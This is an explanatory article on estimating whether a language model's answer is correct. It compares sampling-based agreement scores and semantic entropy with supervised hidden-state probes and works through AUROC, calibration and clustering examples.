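# Sampling-based uncertainty in language models, compared with supervised hidden-state probes

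## Estimating whether a language model's answer is correct

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. When a user asks which protein a drug acts on, the model answers from patterns learned in training, without looking anything up. Some of its answers are false but read much like the true ones. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each answer a score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. A system with a reliable score can use it to decide when to decline a question or send it to a search engine.

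*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". Hedges are the easiest signal to obtain, and they give some information about correctness, since they appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. However, answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

Researchers compute the estimate of correctness separately from the answer, and they test it in much the same way across studies. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) sets out the procedure formally. The model answers questions that have reference answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong against the reference. The estimator then receives the question and the answer, without the reference, and returns an error score. Researchers usually mark only one answer per question. Any further answers the estimator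 generates serve as evidence about that one.

In this set-up, the model has to answer from memory. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) withheld the source passages that accompany some question sets, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Some require a matching string, while others accept any answer with the same meaning and use a second language model to judge. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers on the subject, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often don't state their rule and then compare results that rest on different rules.

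### How a model produces an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or word-pieces, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

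Long answers get low probabilities because they are long. Many methods correct for this by dividing the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the number of tokens. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this step has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

To turn the model's probabilities into text, the software can take the most likely token at every step. This produces the greedy answer, which is in principle the same on every run. The software can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which produces a sampled answer that can differ between runs. Temperature controls how random the draws are. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches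 zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy generation.

These settings differ between studies. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and judged a separate answer generated at 0.1, while Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and judged the greedy answer. A lower temperature makes repeated answers agree more often without making any of them more accurate, so the same agreement rate may not be comparable between papers. If those three tokens were complete answers, the most likely one would make up about 60% of samples at temperature 1 and 78% at temperature 0.5.

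A language model computes token probabilities through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer outputs a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which has 3,584 entries in Alibaba's downloadable model Qwen2.5-7B. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read the hidden states of any layer, but customers of a commercial service normally see only the text and sometimes the token probabilities.

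### Meaning, wording and truth

"Uncertainty" often refers to three different things. When asked for the capital of France, a model may spread its probability evenly over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", in which case the uncertainty is about wording. If the samples instead divide between Paris, Rome and Berlin, the uncertainty is about the meaning of the answer. The third is whether the answer is false, which cannot be determined from any quantity computed from the model alone.

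Language models often word the same answer in different ways. Liang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions. For the three models they ran, answers with the same meaning appeared in more than one form on 59% to 67% of the questions. This variation was only weakly related to correctness, so an estimator that measures the spread of token sequences picks up a lot of variation that is a poor indicator of error. Semantic entropy is meant to address this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

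Uncertainty about meaning is a better guide to falsehood, but an imperfect one. A model can give the same false answer every time. It can also give several different answers even though the most frequent one is right, or because the question has several valid readings. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a needed referent, so a model could answer only by choosing one. Of 471 attempted answers to such questions, 27 stated the assumption or noted the missing context. Disagreement between samples on such a question may be due to the question as much as to any gap in what the model learned.

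Liang and colleagues make a distinction worth adopting between uncertainty and confidence. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no true value to check it against. Confidence is a claim that the answer is correct, so it can be proved wrong. Every method compared below measures something inside or around the model as a proxy for the chance of error.

### Confabulations and consistent errors

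How well the spread of answers can indicate correctness depends on the kind of mistake. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, the correct answer, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. A blog post from OATML, their research group at Oxford, with the same title as the paper, reduces the definition to a practical test, which consists of asking the same question again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

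Repeated sampling does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently, such as those caused by a common misconception or a systematically faulty way of reasoning learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors from the start and warn that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

Tan and colleagues drew 15 sampled answers for every wrong greedy answer. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they classed the mistake as a self-consistent error; if even one differed, they classed it as inconsistent. This rule is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 on each independent try, the chance that 15 tries all agree is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, so more than half of such errors would be classed as inconsistent. With five tries, the chance of full agreement is 77%. The classification therefore depends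 on the number of samples, and also on the temperature. Consistency is better treated as a scale, from answers that change on nearly every try to answers that never change.

The vocabulary is unsettled, which makes papers hard to compare. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the answer repeats across samples and whether its tokens had high probability. It calls wrong answers that change across samples "confabulation" if their token probabilities are low and "drift" if they are high. Confident errors that recur in every sample are "entrenched". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) departs further and applies "confabulation" to errors for which no tested version of the prompt produces a correct answer. That definition could exclude the sotorasib case, where another try can succeed. Below, "confabulation" has the sense that Farquhar and colleagues gave it.

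### Two families of estimator

Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. They need no examples of right and wrong answers, and the simplest versions need only the model's text. Farquhar and colleagues could therefore apply one to GPT-4 when OpenAI exposed neither its token probabilities nor its hidden states. The drawback is having to generate several answers per question. Farquhar and colleagues generated ten, and OATML considers about five enough.

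An accuracy probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It needs only one answer per question, and generating that answer already produces the hidden states, so the probe adds very little computation. Training it requires questions whose answers someone has already marked. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial systems.

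Some other estimators use the token probabilities of a single answer, and others use a second model to judge the answer. Both kinds appear as baselines in later comparisons.

In principle, a model's hidden states contain at least as much information about its uncertainty as its sampled answers do. Liang and colleagues point out that the model computes its token probabilities from hidden states, and that these probabilities determine the spread of meanings across answers. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so whatever the answers show about the model's uncertainty must already be present in the hidden states. They acknowledge that this information may not be usable. A small classifier trained on limited data may miss uncertainty that is obvious from ten sampled answers. The theory doesn't establish which method works better in practice, so that has to be tested by experiment.

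Sampling relies on wrong answers varying, so it fails on self-consistent errors. A probe relies on future questions being similar enough to the marked ones for the learned pattern to carry over. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is often untrue in new situations, and that human markers may miss some errors. Incorrect marks corrupt both the probe's training and its evaluation.

### How to score an estimator

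The usual metric for uncertainty scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half.

Suppose an estimator assigns uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three correct ones. AUROC is the fraction of the six wrong-correct pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores above all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 scores above two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect estimator has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

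Ranking the answers in *Wrong with Confidence* by how tentatively they were worded gave an AUROC of 0.56, a useful reference point at the low end. The score is low mostly because of ties, since the shares given earlier imply that in about two thirds of pairs neither answer contains a hedge.

AUROC measures only ranking. Someone running a system will also want to know its rejection accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the questions still answered after the most uncertain ones are refused. In the example above, the model starts with three right out of five, or 60%. Refusing the answer scored 0.9 raises accuracy to 75%. Refusing the next most uncertain, a correct answer scored 0.5, lowers it to 67%. Refusing the wrong answer scored 0.4 as well raises it to 100%, but leaves only two questions answered. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which they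 call AURAC. AURAC depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, refusing questions at random leaves it right about 90% of the time, so even an uninformative estimator gets an AURAC near 0.9. AURAC can compare estimators on one model and one set of questions, but it is a poor guide across models.

Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. If a system reports 70% confidence on a group of answers, about 70% of them should be correct. The common summary is expected calibration error. One sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

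$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 there and zero in the second bin. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06.

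Good calibration does not imply good ranking, or vice versa. Liang and colleagues give the extreme case of an estimator that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but it cannot distinguish between answers. Halving every confidence value leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin calibration. Some scores are not probabilities. For example, the semantic entropy of ten samples with ten different meanings is about 2.3 in natural-log units. This score can be used to rank answers, but it must be converted before it can be read as a chance of error.

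*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share of samples that agree on one meaning matches the probability that the answer is correct, using models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The two matched reliably only for base models, which have had only next-token training, and only when the models answered directly in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, systematically disrupted the match, as did step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so 80% agreement among samples should not be treated as an 80% chance of being right without a check on questions with known answers.

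Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that try to predict correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. The comparison between sampling and probes therefore rests mostly on AUROC, which makes it better evidence of which answers to doubt first than of how much to doubt them.

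## Agreement among repeated answers

The simplest sampling method counts how many sampled answers match the answer in question. It grew out of a technique for choosing answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Greedy generation produces one chain of steps, and a single slip can spoil it. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per problem instead, ignored the steps, and took the most frequent final answer:

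$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$, $m$ is the number of chains, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. They named the method self-consistency and hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer by different routes, while faulty chains tend to reach different ones. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain from Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled chains subtracted in different orders and both gave the correct answer, 25.

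On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from memory, with exact matches rising from 28.9% to 33.8%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its reasoning chain. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

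As a side result, Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains agreeing with the winning answer was "highly correlated" with accuracy, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. They showed this only on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. But this confidence score can be computed from the model's text alone, and researchers soon applied it to factual questions.

### Agreement score and vote share

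To compute an agreement score, one generates the answer to be judged, usually the greedy one, and then samples $N$ further answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. The score for answer $a$ is the share of samples that match it:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(a_i \equiv a).$$

The symbol $\equiv$ stands for the rule used to judge whether two answers are the same. The rule may compare strings, ignoring case and punctuation, or use a second model to compare meanings.

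Many papers instead report the vote share, which is the share of the most frequent answer, $\max_a A(a)$. In *CaliDist* (2026), for example, an answer that appears in 12 of 15 samples gets a confidence of 0.8. The two scores are equal when the greedy answer is also the most frequent one. They can differ because greedy generation picks the most likely token at each step, while the vote share counts all wordings of an answer together. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France and its first token is "Rome" with probability 0.40, "Paris" with probability 0.35, and "The" with probability 0.25, where "The" always continues to "The capital of France is Paris". The greedy answer is Rome, with an agreement score of around 0.40, but the most frequent answer is Paris, with a vote share of around 0.60. The vote share suits a system that returns the most frequent answer, but it would overstate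 confidence in the greedy answer here, so the agreement score is better for a system that returns the greedy answer.

The vote share is also biased upward in small samples, because it uses the largest of several noisy counts. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the true share of each is 0.50, but the average vote share is 0.69 with five samples and 0.62 with ten. Agreement with a separately generated answer doesn't have this bias.

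Another variant counts the judged answer as one of the votes. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) divides by $K+1$ when there are $K$ samples, so six matches out of ten give 7/11, or 0.64, and no matches give 0.09. With a fixed number of samples, the ranking of questions stays the same, so AUROC does too, but calibration changes.

### What ten samples can resolve

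Suppose that of ten sampled answers six mean A, three mean B and one means C, and that the greedy answer is A. The agreement score is 0.6. This is an estimate of the probability that a fresh sample would match A, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15.$$

Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.83 for the proportion of answers that are A. Ten samples are thus enough to show that the model is undecided, but not whether A is its majority answer.

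The noise matters most when the aim is to tell two questions apart. The table shows how likely the sampled scores are to be in the right order when one question has a true agreement of 0.6 and the other 0.8, counting ties as half, as AUROC does.

| Samples per question | Standard error at 0.6 | Chance of ranking 0.6 below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 92% |

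The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample count, so halving it takes four times as many samples. It takes 40 samples per question for the gap between scores of 0.6 and 0.8 to equal two standard errors of the difference. With five samples, the score can take only six values, so many questions tie.

These figures make small samples look worse than they are in practice, since many questions are not borderline. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 questions from Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. All ten were correct on 48.2% of the questions and none were on 36.5%, leaving about 15% in between. Five samples are enough to distinguish a question the model always answers the same way from one it answers differently each time. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency, but that score appears to rely on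 counting correct samples, which an estimator in use can't do because it has no reference answers. A question with no correct samples may have ten different wrong answers or the same one ten times.

### Checking longer answers sentence by sentence

Comparing whole answers doesn't work for long text, because no two sampled biographies of the same person will match. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore scored one sentence at a time. They generated a main passage at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1 from the same prompt, and compared each sentence of the main passage with all 20. If the model has learned a fact, the other passages should repeat it or at least not contradict it.

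They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, compares the sentence with the closest sentence in each sampled passage.
- A question-answering system answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence, once from the main passage and once from each sample, and the score is based on how often the two answers differ.
- An n-gram model, which holds simple word counts from the main passage and the samples, flags a sentence if one of its words is rare in them.
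- A natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another, gives the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- A language model receives each sample and the sentence and answers whether the sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

In the last two variants the sentence's score is an average over samples. For NLI it is

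$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n),$$

where $r_i$ is sentence $i$ and $S^n$ is the $n$th sampled passage. With yes or no answers, the prompted version is simply one minus an agreement score for the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with 1,908 sentences that human annotators had marked for accuracy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting inaccurate sentences, where a perfect score is 100 and chance is 73, the percentage of sentences that were inaccurate. The prompted version scored 93.4 and the NLI version 92.5. The best score from GPT-3's token probabilities was 87.5, and the other three versions scored between 82.0 and 85.6. On the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not invented throughout, the prompted version scored 53.2,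 compared with 38.9 for token probabilities and 29.7 for chance.

Part of the prompted version's lead came from using ChatGPT as the checker. With four samples, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 76.5 when ChatGPT did the checking and 73.1 when GPT-3 checked its own text. ChatGPT may also have drawn on facts from its training. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9. That gap roughly shows how much was lost by using the model's own samples instead of a reference.

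### Agreement on short factual questions since 2025

Newer studies give stronger evidence for using agreement on short answers. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), drew 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that includes many obscure people and places. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taking ten samples per question at temperature 0.7. Agreement with the greedy answer had a mean AUROC of 0.793 when an NLI model matched answers by meaning. Comparing normalised strings was simpler and did almost as well on these answers of a few words, with a mean of 0.791. Comparing only the first word lowered the AUROC to 0.752. The meaning-based score did better on PopQA (0.839) than on TriviaQA (0.748).

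Gabriel and Wang found that a score computed without sampling did slightly better than meaning-based agreement, with a mean AUROC of 0.820. The score measures how concentrated the probability is among the model's 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of the greedy answer. Its advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so they describe the two methods as matched. They argue that the first token largely settles a short factual answer, so drawing ten samples takes a lot of computation to estimate a spread that the token probabilities already show. Wang and colleagues had found token probabilities useless for choosing among reasoning chains, but there the answer comes only after many steps. Sampling is still useful when the token probabilities are hidden.

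A better formula for scoring the same samples seems unlikely to add much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of samples with an NLI model and collected the results in a matrix. Most published agreement methods reduce such a matrix to one number. The simplest averages over all pairs, which gives $(6^2 + 3^2 + 1^2)/100 = 0.46$ for the ten-answer example. To estimate the best that any formula could do, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the whole matrix. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, another set of factual questions, the best existing formula performed nearly as well as the trained network for all three models they tested. The best formula varied from case to case, and a different network might have performed better, but the result suggests that improvements have to come from new evidence. Adding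 answers from a second language model raised the estimated best performance, even in some cases where the second model was the weaker one.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports a much lower AUROC of 0.638 for agreement among five samples. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the test pooled just 600 responses from three domains, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

### How temperature changes the score

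In the earlier three-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the top answer's expected share from 0.60 to 0.78. Raising it to 2 would lower the share to 0.47 without changing the model itself.

Changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of questions by agreement. Suppose one question has a leading answer with probability 0.50 and ten alternatives at 0.05 each, and another has a leading answer at 0.55 and one alternative at 0.45. At temperature 1, the second question has the higher agreement. At temperature 0.5, the leading answer rises to 0.91 for the first question but only 0.60 for the second, because a low temperature nearly eliminates many weak alternatives but leaves a single strong one with substantial probability. The choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much uncertainty spread across many weak alternatives counts relative to uncertainty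 between two strong answers.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) warned that sampling methods should not be expected to work at very low temperature, where nearly every sample is the same. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how agreement changes with temperature. They took an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles and ran it ten times on each of 296 questions, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average vote share fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose, while accuracy stayed within a point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. The study tested forecasting rather than recall of facts, but it shows that agreement can change substantially with little change in accuracy.

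Studies that looked for the best temperature mostly found it between 0.7 and 1. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), where models assessed the quality of responses, calibration error was lowest at 0.7 for most models and highest at 0, as expected, because every sample then agrees and the score is always 1. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found an optimum between 0.7 and 1.0 for flagging content. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) states that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but its results don't show this clearly. The more and less accurate groups of reasoning chains that its signal separated differed in accuracy by 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. With 300 problems per setting, chance could account for most of that variation.

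None of these three studies used factual recall, and the best temperature may differ there. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) call the role of temperature "fundamental" and its effect understudied, and point out that finding a good value usually requires a search that takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, skipped a temperature sweep because each extra value would have required 685,000 more generations.

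### More samples, or different wordings

Extra samples bring the score closer to the model's true rate of agreement, but the returns diminish quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 chains give most of the accuracy gain from voting. For SelfCheckGPT with ChatGPT as the checker, going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human ratings only from 76.5 to 78.3. Among the newer studies, the one on content moderation also found steady but diminishing gains, and *Entropy trajectory shape* found that its main result held with 3, 5 or 10 samples. Extra samples don't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

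Rewording the question between samples changes what the agreement score measures. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) distinguishes repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, which measures the uncertainty of the output, from sampling across different prompts, which also measures the model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1912 in every sample under one phrasing and to 1913 in every sample under another. Agreement is 1 within each phrasing, but combining the samples reveals the conflict. However, if a paraphrase slightly changes the question's meaning, correct answers can disagree too.

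Varying the prompt improved accuracy much less than sampling did. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, generated a greedy answer for each order and took the majority. This raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 19.2%, while 40 samples from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%. The experiment tested voting on maths problems and reordered examples without rephrasing the question, so it doesn't show whether paraphrases help to detect factual errors. Xue and colleagues mention earlier work that found rewording questions useful for detecting such errors, and they consider rewording compatible with their own method.

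### Whether agreement is calibrated

A model's vote shares are calibrated if answers with a share of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this holds for base models answering directly but often fails for instruction-tuned ones. Two of their four question sets were factual, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which keeps the standard error of each vote share at or below 0.07, too small to explain large gaps between vote share and accuracy. When instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, they were typically overconfident, with vote shares higher than the share of winning answers that were correct.

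Model size made little difference to the calibration of the base models. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. A weak model gets fewer questions right, but its samples also disagree more.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training objective. Suppose a base model's vote share averages 70% on some group of questions, but its winning answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so next-token training should close the gap. This works only if the model can compute how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. Training on human preferences has a different objective, which doesn't train the model to close the gap. To test this, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base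 version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated, while a version with further training on preferences was significantly miscalibrated.

The same account predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before answering, since the model can't predict its answer in advance. The clear failures were in mathematics, and they included underconfidence. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. The direction of the error also varies between models. In the response-judging tests of *Calibrating LLM Judges*, agreement was overconfident for Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but underconfident for two models based on Alibaba's Qwen 32B. A correction from vote share to probability therefore has to be fitted separately for each model, at the temperature and in the answer style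 that the system will use.

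## Grouping answers by meaning and measuring their spread

An agreement score depends only on how many samples match the judged answer, so it is the same whether the other samples all give one alternative or each give a different one. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, then measures how spread out the whole distribution is across the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published the journal version in 2024.

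### Why exact matching fails

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and $\ln k$ when $k$ outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In the earlier ten-answer example, six samples mean A, three mean B and one means C. Suppose A is Paris, and the model writes "Paris" three times, "It's Paris" twice and "The capital of France is Paris" once, while B and C have one wording each. A program that compares exact strings finds five different answers with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.50 nats. Grouping by meaning leaves shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.90. If the model had worded each of the six A answers differently, the entropy over strings would have been 1.97, but the entropy over meanings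 would have stayed at 0.90.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how much grouping helps detect errors. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the probabilities of the token sequences without grouping. The models answered in full sentences averaging 96 characters, so the same answer could be worded in many ways. Grouping probably helps less when answers are only a few words long, as in Gabriel and Wang's tests of agreement scores.

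### The algorithm

The method begins by sampling $M$ answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1, restricting each token to the 50 most likely and to the smallest set that held 90% of the probability. They report that the results were not particularly sensitive to these settings.

A second model then tests pairs of answers for entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The test includes the question, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge because its decisions agreed well with human raters' decisions. A small natural language inference (NLI) model such as DeBERTa can also judge entailment.

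The software builds the clusters greedily, taking the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. In the running example, this produces clusters of six, three and one.

The last step is to estimate the probability of each cluster and compute the entropy. When the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a cluster $C_i$ is the summed probability of the answers in it, rescaled so that all clusters sum to 1:

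$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x).$$

The rescaling is necessary because the samples cover only some of the possible answers, and because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose the three wordings of A have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, B has 0.25 and C has 0.05. The total is 0.80 when each wording is counted once. Dividing by this total gives clusters A, B and C probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, so the semantic entropy is 0.83.

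The discrete version needs only text. It replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the samples:

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

This gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.90. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), which covers predicting semantic entropy from hidden states, prints the number of clusters in the denominator instead of the number of samples. This is apparently a mistake, since dividing the cluster sizes of six, three and one by three gives 2, 1 and 0.33, which cannot be probabilities.

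Adding token probabilities to the counts makes little difference. Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-based and probability-weighted versions of semantic entropy performed similarly. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the two versions' values tracked each other closely on average, although the weighted version did better when a very rare meaning was overrepresented among the samples.

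Longer texts need an extra step, as they do with agreement scores. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then averaged the results for each claim. This average detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

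### How entropy differs from agreement

Suppose six of ten samples mean A. If three of the others mean B and one means C, semantic entropy is 0.90. If the other four all mean different things, it is 1.23, although agreement with A is 0.6 in both cases. It is not clear that A is more doubtful in the second case. Four unrelated alternatives may indicate that the model knows little about the subject, but three samples that mean B make B a stronger rival to A than any single stray answer would be. Semantic entropy assumes that more scattered answers indicate more uncertainty, and only experiments can show how well that assumption holds.

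Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any particular answer. In the running example, it is 0.90 whether the system returns A or C, while the agreement score is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for C. *Generating with Confidence* tested both kinds of score and found that answer-specific scores better predicted whether an answer was right. The difference matters less when a system always returns the greedy answer, which usually belongs to the largest cluster.

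### Where clustering goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the entailment test is too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three sampled answers they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. A full date entails its year but not the reverse, so the samples fell into two clusters and the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Clusters of two and one give a discrete entropy of 0.64 instead of zero. Entropy over token sequences did not flag the answer, because the sentences were nearly identical.

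Accepting entailment in one direction would fix the BSkyB case but cause other errors. "1998" would then match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. The right rule depends on how precise the answer needs to be.

Greedy clustering also assumes that equivalence is transitive, so that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Entailment models don't guarantee this, so the same answers can get different scores depending on their order. Suppose a model matches X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. If Y comes first, X and Z both join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If the order is X, Y, Z, then Y joins X's cluster, but the software compares Z only with X and opens a second cluster, which raises the entropy to 0.64.

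Some researchers replace the entailment test with sentence embeddings, which are vectors computed by a separate model so that texts with similar content lie close together. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* because they needed a test that worked in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as well as English. They grouped answers whose multilingual embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75, a threshold they chose after native speakers checked the results. But embeddings partly reflect topic, so incompatible answers about the same thing may end up in one cluster. This error lowers the entropy, while matching too strictly raises it. The term "semantic entropy" may therefore refer to rather different measurements in different papers.

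When a question has many correct answers, a well-informed model can have high semantic entropy while being right every time, even if the clustering is perfect. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions, with up to 722 acceptable answers each.

### Graded similarity and graphs

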